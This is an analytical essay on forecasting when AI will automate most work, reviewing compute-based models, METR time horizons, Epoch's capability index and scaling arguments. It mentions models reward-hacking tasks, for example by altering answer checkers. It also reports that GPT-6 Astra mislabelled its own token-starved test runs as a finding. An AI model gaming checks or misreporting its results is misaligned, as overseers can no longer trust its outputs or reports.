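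His central estimate was that automating every task would require 10^36 FLOP with the methods of 2022. He assumed that AI would go from automating 1% of tasks to 20% as effective compute grew by two orders of magnitude, and from 20% to 100% as it grew by another four. Those last four orders of magnitude are his *effective-compute gap*. He estimated its size from seven kinds of evidence, including how the abilities of AI systems vary with their size and how animal behaviour varies with brain size. Developers would need ten years to cross the gap if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and 3.7 years if it grew 12-fold a year.

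They may cross it faster than these trends suggest, because partly automated work speeds up the rest. In the model, investors notice AI's potential once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research tasks, and from then on they spend on chips and research as fast as they can. AI systems also do more and more of the research.

How much research speeds itself up depends on the return to research effort. Davidson sets this return at 1.25, so doubling the effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. This doubles the research effort, which yields slightly more than another doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the return were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before unless developers bought more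 chips.

Alexander reports that adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The feedback has an even larger effect on what happens after AI can do most research. In one run with 2025 data, effective compute grew by about five orders of magnitude from 2022 to 2028 and by about ten in the two years around full automation. Some of that speed is an artefact, because the model assumes a fully trained system is available as soon as a better algorithm is discovered. Real developers would have to wait months for each training run.

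### The 2025 update

In February 2025, John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and found that full automation moved more than a decade closer. He made two changes, which had the following effects separately and together:

| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
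| Both changes | Late 2028 |

For the first change, he replaced Davidson's growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year with Epoch AI's trends, which together gave about 12-fold.

For the second change, he estimated that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had been trained with about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Because Davidson had placed six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, this implied that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than Davidson had assumed. The effects of the two changes overlap, because lowering the requirement saves less time when effective compute is growing quickly.

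Crox usually gives the date as "around 2030", which is the average of three scenarios:

| Scenario | AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Growth in compute and efficiency | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | No slowdown | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Modest slowdown | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Serious slowdown | About 2035 |

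Little time remains for the aggressive scenario to come true. The central scenario required AI systems to be able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027.

The 2.5% figure is the weakest part of the update. Crox conceded that it was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He supported it partly with tests comparing AI systems with human experts on research tasks, so the update isn't purely a forecast from inputs. Without those test results, the model's date would be late 2034.

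The assumption that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year for a while is also open to doubt, because the largest run on public record, Grok 4's, is already well below that trend. In a later discussion, Crox conceded that his scenario understated the cost of data centres. He had assumed a final training run would take about half of a company's compute budget, but the true share may be closer to 5%.

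Alexander and Crox both rely on Epoch AI's data, but Crox has effective compute growing 12-fold a year and Alexander 10.7-fold. Both put efficiency gains at threefold a year, so the difference comes from physical compute. Crox used the roughly fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly in the compute of training runs. Alexander multiplied separate trends for spending, hardware prices and the length of training runs, which gives only 3.6-fold. Epoch AI's own breakdown of compute growth also came out lower than the growth it measured directly.

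Their figures for the older forecasts are harder to reconcile. Crox calculated 2.5-fold growth from the settings in Davidson's model, and Cotra's trends after 2025 multiply to the same number. Alexander gives 3.6-fold for both forecasts. He may have been thinking of the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025, or he may have mistakenly repeated his figure for the growth of physical compute in Epoch AI's data, which is also 3.6. If 2.5 is right, the older forecasts underestimated growth by even more than he thinks.

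Alexander also attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth rates alone. In Crox's calculation, those rates account for only about half of the change, and the rest comes from the estimate of how much research AI could already automate.

### Do the anchors mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Evolution needed an enormous amount because it searched blindly. Gradient descent, the method by which developers adjust a neural network to reduce its errors, needs much less, and whatever researchers invent next may need less still. In his view, Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake of assuming that people who obtain a certain amount of compute will know how to get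 a certain result from it.

He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did. He had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review on Astral Codex Ten. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Cotra hadn't made. She had estimated when one crude method would become affordable. Someone might discover a cheaper method before then, so her date was closer to a soft upper limit than to a prediction. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to understate it in the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other methods. Karnofsky had already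 made this argument on his blog, Cold Takes, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed there with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. The date is an upper limit only if the crude method would work, and he suspected it wouldn't. He thought a GPT-style model trained with the methods of the time would stop improving soon after about the level GPT-4 would reach. Karnofsky didn't insist on that exact design, but he thought something similar was a strong contender, particularly with decades of further research.

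The evidence since then favours Karnofsky on this point, though not decisively. Leading models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and Yudkowsky's doubt was about the older methods.

Treating Cotra's date as an upper limit makes it easier to defend but less useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, "probably by 2050" will have been correct, but it wouldn't have helped a funder choose between a two-year project and a ten-year programme. Karnofsky didn't treat the date only as a limit. In his summary of Cotra's method, he called it the best available way to make a "best guess estimate", and his own best guesses were similar to its results.

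Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which is where AI forecasters always put human-level AI, according to a half-joking law attributed to the writer Charles Platt. He took this as a sign that she had adjusted her assumptions until they gave an acceptable answer. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away and that other people had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same analysis. These differences show that the method doesn't force a 30-year median, but also that it does little to constrain readers who bring different assumptions to it.

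Some readers on Astral Codex Ten returned to this suspicion in 2026, when one suggested that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to keep the date reasonable-sounding. Another replied that she had little room to do so, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress in machine learning existed when she wrote and most of her other inputs turned out to be about right. The first reader answered that in 2022 Cotra gave about five reasons for moving her median to 2040, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had other ways to reach an earlier date. She did, but that is weak evidence that she adjusted her forecast to please other people.

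### One parameter or many?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's forecast was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computation) would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford any requirement, even that of the evolution anchor. He added in passing that readers should be wary of her assumed rate of algorithmic progress, since she had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

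On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that continued growth in computing power is only a background assumption, like the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth. He argues that the model is still useful because it calculates *when* AI would arrive if the assumption holds. He concedes that the passing remark was right, because algorithmic progress turned out to be the input that made the forecast wrong.

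The rough calculation above, which gave 2047, lets us test both claims by changing one input at a time:

| Change | Date at which 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Computation stops getting cheaper in 2025 | 2067 |
| Efficiency improves threefold a year from 2020 | 2033 |

Without cheaper hardware, the date moves by two decades, because only hardware and algorithms can drive growth once spending reaches its limit. But Alexander is also right that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to today's estimates. The 2033 date does require algorithms to become more than a million times as efficient between 2020 and 2033, though, so Cotra would have had to raise any caps on algorithmic progress that ruled this out.

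Cotra had a reasonable argument for a low rate. Hernandez and Brown had studied one narrow task with a clear score, and she thought researchers would progress more slowly towards a transformative model, which they couldn't yet build or test. But most later estimates of the rate for language models were higher than Hernandez and Brown's.

Alexander considers the rest of the forecast a success. He argues that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra bet it would be, and sees only two sharp changes in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before her report, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He doesn't think the second change was large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He also defends the average of the anchors, arguing that removing all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon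 of hours to days barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

One critic of the review thought this defence was much too generous. Cotra's forecast depends on the relationship between training compute and ability, and reasoning models changed that relationship. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold compute increases between GPT generations and still performed much better than GPT-4. The critic saw this as just the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about.

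Another participant in that exchange answered that reasoning can't replace larger training runs for long. Each extra step of reasoning costs money on every question, and for hard tasks the total soon exceeds what a human expert would charge. On this view, developers got roughly two years of progress from reasoning at little cost, then depended on training compute again. If so, reasoning would shift Cotra's date by a couple of years and leave her method intact. But a forecaster in 2020 could not have known how large the shift would be, and Cotra's model had no input for it.

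The same critic also objected to averaging the anchors. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is approximately right. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of four or five. But Cotra's anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and the highest depends on how fast a nematode computes. The critic thought that a procedure that produces such an anchor gives us reason to distrust the others too, even if the errors at the two extremes cancel.

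The complaint weakens Cotra's probabilities more than her median. Alexander's test shows that the median holds up without the extreme anchors. But most of her 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 came from the lifetime anchor, so anyone who discards the extremes has to discard most of that probability too, unless they allow that effective compute might grow faster than Cotra assumed.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had proposed this about two years after Cotra's report. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. If a forecaster follows his advice and gives equal odds to efficiency growing 1.3-fold and threefold a year, the rough calculation above puts about half of the probability near 2033 and half near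 2047, even with the requirement fixed at 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

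## Forecasting from benchmarks and task lengths

Forecasters who work from test results don't need to guess, as Cotra did, how much compute would be enough. They choose a measure of what AI systems can do, fit a trend to its past values, decide which value would mark the arrival of the AI they care about, and calculate when the trend will reach it. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the arithmetic is the same as for effective compute. A 16-fold improvement, for example, takes four doublings, or two years at one doubling every six months. Forecasters don't use compute as an input, but they still assume that whatever drove the trend, including growth in compute, will continue.

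### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the method. The test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Skilled people are timed as they attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

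Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *β* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so if *β* is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

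METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that a 12-hour horizon means a model can replace 12 hours of human labour. The model may do the work much faster, though people often take the figure to mean that it can work alone for 12 hours.

The choice of curve can cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, occasionally fails very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

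### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar curve, with benchmarks in place of tasks:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. The researchers estimate all these numbers together from many models' scores on many benchmarks. They can therefore compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, if other models share benchmarks with each of them.

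Suppose *a* is 0.1 for some benchmark and the best model scores 50%. At 14 points a year, the frontier's recent pace, the best score will be 80% after one year and 94% after two. If *a* is 0.3, the score will be above 98% after one year. Epoch AI therefore expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can distinguish models over a wider range of ability.

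An index point has no meaning outside the statistical model that defines it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also depend on modelling assumptions. A rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. The index is therefore better evidence about which AI model is ahead than about whether progress is speeding up. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the scores is relying on the intervals between them being meaningful.

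In November 2026 Epoch AI switched from a frequentist to a Bayesian method of calculating the index. The old method found the capability values that best fit the scores. The new one starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown, updates them on the scores, and produces a probability distribution over all the values at once. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch AI now gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

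The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score, taken literally, implies unlimited capability. Analysts have to replace it with a slightly lower score. With *a* at 0.1, using 99% puts the model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% puts it 69 points above. The model's scores on other benchmarks lower the estimate, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice still matters.

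To get a date from the index, a forecaster also needs a human score to compare against. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into four kinds and places groups of people on each scale. It estimates that AI systems have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. On "fluid intelligence", they have probably passed the average person, and a linear extrapolation has them passing the top groups in 2027 and 2028. But four of the model's ten runs converged on a different solution, which places the human groups differently and shifts the dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

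### A one-year test

Extrapolating METR's trend from February 2025 would have given too low a forecast for a year later. METR's original paper, published in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A year of growth at that pace, or 1.7 doublings, would have brought the horizon to 3.3 hours by February 2026, but METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes.

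The two measurements aren't strictly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, after the 60-minute figure but before the 12-hour one. The mistake had made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A change of this size can't explain a forecast that was too low by a factor of 3.6.

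Opus 4.6's result also depends heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, and without the public tasks its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems where the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a handful of tasks. Even the lower figure is more than double the forecast. It implies that the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, compared with 3.4 for the full suite.

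The old trend also misled people close to the data. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member recalls making forecasts for 2026 when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the staff member thought the software forecasts were much too conservative.

The ECI did better in a similar test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 in November 2025 and put the pace of progress at about 15 points a year, which predicts a score of 169 a year later. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, about four months ahead of the prediction. Both forecasts were too low, but a forecaster using the ECI would have started from a trend that already included the reasoning models.

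### Which years to fit

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, depending on where the fit starts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and taking a working year as 2,000 hours, they lead to very different dates:

| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
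| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date for the year-long horizon by more than two years. The choice of threshold matters too, but less when growth is fast. Requiring a working year instead of a month delays the date by almost two years on the slowest trend and by less than one on the fastest. Neither threshold is equivalent to transformative AI, which might need much more than competence at long software tasks or might arrive through some other ability.

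Changing the tasks also changes the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's earlier suite and 131 days on the new one. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

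The longest window has the most data, but it averages over changes in how developers train models. Using the shortest window assumes that the recent pace will last. Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's series sped up by 40% that October, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) treats some of this speedup as temporary. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute and can't expand as fast, but still gives a median of three years to AI of human-level generality.

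The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and most long-running benchmarks test those subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much. If so, the 89-day trend is a poor guide to when AI will run a company, though a fair one to when it will write most software.

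### How the measures wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be very hard for AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. A better model can now gain at most two points, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

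The problems had also changed in between. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and this version has 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53 for Time Horizon 1.1, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or the task was easy to *reward-hack*. A model reward-hacks a task when it passes without doing what the task was meant to test, for example by altering the program that checks its answer. If METR counts such passes as successes, its estimate of the model's time horizon will be too long.

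Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software through which a model receives a task and takes actions. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI systems learn to act in unfamiliar environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, and 62.7% with its standard harness. If a forecaster plots one developer's best setup against another's default, part of the difference in scores will come from the harnesses.

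METR's suite lacks long tasks above all. It has 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. By May, METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treated measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

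Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the 196-day doubling time gives about 33 hours by mid-November, and the 89-day doubling time gives about 110. Both are longer than the longest task in the suite, so nobody can now settle which doubling time was right.

### What METR's critics say

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of claims about AI progress, reject the vertical axis of METR's graph. They argue in *The latest AI scaling graph - and why it hardly makes sense* (2025) that two tasks can take a person equally long but differ enormously in difficulty for a machine. The choice of tasks therefore largely determines the horizon. Marcus and Davis also object to extending a trend in software tasks to tasks in general.

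METR chose its tasks to cover skills used in research and software engineering, and has never claimed that they represent all work. It concedes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the selection. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 METR post, found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing at a similar rate. At a doubling every 196 days, computer use would reach a given horizon about three to three and a half years after software. Marcus and Davis are therefore right that there is no single horizon. But horizons in most of the other fields METR examined were also growing exponentially, which would be surprising if the trend came only from the choice of software tasks.

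Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the "METR Graph"* focuses on METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR found many of its testers through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, so he doubts that they were representative or had much reason to hurry. METR's original paper gives his doubts some support. On a small set of real maintenance tasks in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

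METR later confirmed that the task times are noisy. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest, because the highest values in noisy data are more likely to be overestimates. One attempt to correct for this cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR says the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

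How much errors in the human time estimates affect a forecast depends on whether they change with task length. If every estimate is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. Correcting the error moves the threshold date later by 2.3 doublings, or about fifteen months on the slowest trend. If only the estimates for long tasks are too long, the error inflates the newest models' horizons most, which makes the trend too steep.

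Other critics accept the method but object to how little data it rests on. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range METR covered with only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's result, even unintentionally, by training on similar work. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the substantial overlap between the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released 15 months later and is clearly better. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit differently shaped growth curves, which would give very different forecast dates.

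In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors answered a related complaint by saying that the team had wanted a measure people could interpret and had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. METR's January 2026 note on limitations concedes more to the critics. Its author, who also worked on the paper, thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, but stands by the core results.

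The data support rapid growth over several years much better than they support any particular doubling time since 2024. METR's usual interval runs from half to double its estimate, and most of the reasonable alternative analyses it tried make the recent horizons shorter. But even half of Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon is six times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon.

### High scores and finished work

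Epoch AI has tested whether high benchmark scores translate into useful work by giving AI systems tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Reviewers judge the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. In the October round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

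Work that meets 65% of a task's requirements still fails, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, but it produced one too cluttered to read easily. The AI systems generally did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement.

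By 17 November, Epoch AI had repeated the test with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, although those two models lead the ECI.

A benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* supports the same conclusion. Its projects would take people several weeks and are built from thousands of files, such as emails and meeting transcripts. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks.

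Such low completion rates don't necessarily mean that automation is far away. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it completes the whole task 12% of the time. If the chance rises to 99%, it does so 82% of the time. A small improvement on a benchmark that gives partial credit could therefore make a large difference to an employer. Epoch AI has already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

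### Adding the gaps

Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to account for this difference in a forecast. He and Nikola Jurkovic developed a method called "benchmarks and gaps" for the timelines research published alongside the scenario in April 2025. They used it to forecast when a *superhuman coder* would be developed, meaning an AI system that can do all the coding for an AI company's research at the level of the company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

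The forecaster begins by extrapolating scores on RE-Bench to estimate when AI systems will match the best human experts on it. She then lists the ways in which the real job is harder. The tasks take longer and involve larger bodies of code, nobody supplies a quick score, and an engineer has to juggle several projects and know how one particular company works. The AI must also be fast and cheap enough. For each of these gaps she estimates how much *additional* time developers will need once they have crossed the earlier ones, so that she doesn't count the same difficulty twice. She also adds an allowance for gaps she has overlooked:

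date = date of matching experts on the benchmark + total time to cross the gaps ÷ average speed-up of research

The last term is included because AI systems will help close the later gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic gave each quantity a probability distribution and ran the calculation many times with random draws from these distributions.

Suppose that AI systems match the experts on the benchmark at the end of 2026, that closing the remaining gaps to a superhuman coder would take 42 months at the ordinary pace of research, and that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average. The superhuman coder then arrives 28 months later, in spring 2029. If the gaps are twice as large, it arrives in late summer 2031. Moving the benchmark date by six months moves the arrival date by only six months.

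The benchmark is the better-measured part of this forecast, but most of the uncertainty is in the gaps, which forecasters largely have to estimate by judgment. Models may already be close to saturating the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of its attempts on each of the four RE-Bench tasks that its predecessor couldn't pass reliably, though METR's pass marks may be lower than the level of the best experts. As benchmarks saturate, more of the forecast depends on the gaps. Forecasters can use tests like Epoch AI's to see which gaps remain, and if Epoch AI repeats them for several years, they can fit a trend to those results too.

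## Linking compute to capability

Growth in compute helps drive benchmark trends, and it may slow within a few years. To estimate how much a slowdown would delay AI, forecasters need to know how much each additional unit of compute improves capability.

### What more training buys

Toby Ord thinks it buys surprisingly little. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, he starts from the scaling laws that OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020. They found that a language model's prediction error was proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. If accuracy means 1 divided by the error, then

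compute needed ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling the accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. One of OpenAI's graphs shows this, with the error falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. If a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, an increase that large takes 8.6 years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows that much in 5.1 years.

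Ord adds that better algorithms haven't changed this relationship. They make every level of accuracy cheaper by the same factor, and the next level still costs as many times more than the last. (Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this, since the gains they measured grew with scale.)

None of this measures the practical value of the accuracy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord agrees that each was a very noticeable improvement. He suggests that the leaders of AI companies liked the scaling laws because they could still increase their spending so much. Even if a model needed thousands of times more compute than any earlier experiment, a large company could afford it, and a system that could do half of all human work would repay almost any cost.

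The arithmetic can also get cheaper. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) treats the compute in a scaling law as an abstract quantity of work. A developer's cost depends on how efficiently real machines do that work, so scaling stays affordable only if efficiency keeps improving.

OpenAI has claimed a much better return, pointing out that its compute and its revenue have both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Revenue also pays for compute, and he doesn't think that buying ten times as much compute in one year would have brought in ten times as much revenue.

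### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer. Ord (2025) compares the two in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, using two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both graphs show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students.

When o1 used 100 times as much inference compute, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would therefore take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much compute. In OpenAI's graph for the next model, o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from 26% to 88%, which is roughly consistent with this estimate.

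Ord then converts these figures into generations of GPT models, each of which he takes to be about a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Earlier research suggests that a developer needs about 1,000 times as much inference compute to match a hundredfold increase in training. Doubling the orders of magnitude again for reinforcement learning gives a million:

| Where the developer adds compute | Increase needed for one GPT generation |
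|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100× |
| Inference | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× |

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because developers had done so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. Ord estimates that another millionfold increase from there would require five years of the world's electricity.

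He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* splits the improvement from an ordinary model to a reasoning model into two parts. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when answer length stayed the same. Letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long, at up to 30 times the cost per answer, added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain.

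Ord concludes that compute will contribute less to progress than it has since 2020, perhaps half as much, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later. It cautions that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on other work, so costs may fall more slowly for useful work.

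Epoch AI also distrusts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 graphs, so outsiders have to estimate the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison, scores rose more than twice as fast with one reinforcement-learning method as with another. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the requirement can change. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the cost.

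Ord is cautious about drawing conclusions from these graphs. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, another of his Forethought essays, he notes that o1's curve looks much like what a developer would get from brute force. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the graph doesn't show this.

His ranking of the three kinds of compute seems sounder than his multiples. The slowdown he expects hasn't appeared in benchmarks yet. METR measured a 12-hour horizon four months after his essay on reinforcement learning, and the top score on Epoch AI's index was ahead of trend in November 2026. He expected most of the slowing in 2027 and later, so this is only mild evidence against him.

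### What an hour of AI work costs

If longer horizons come from spending more on each task, METR's trend could show what AI can do long before anyone would pay for it. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* tests this with a METR chart of performance against spending. Ord divides the cost of each task by the time a skilled person would need, which gives an hourly rate comparable to a wage.

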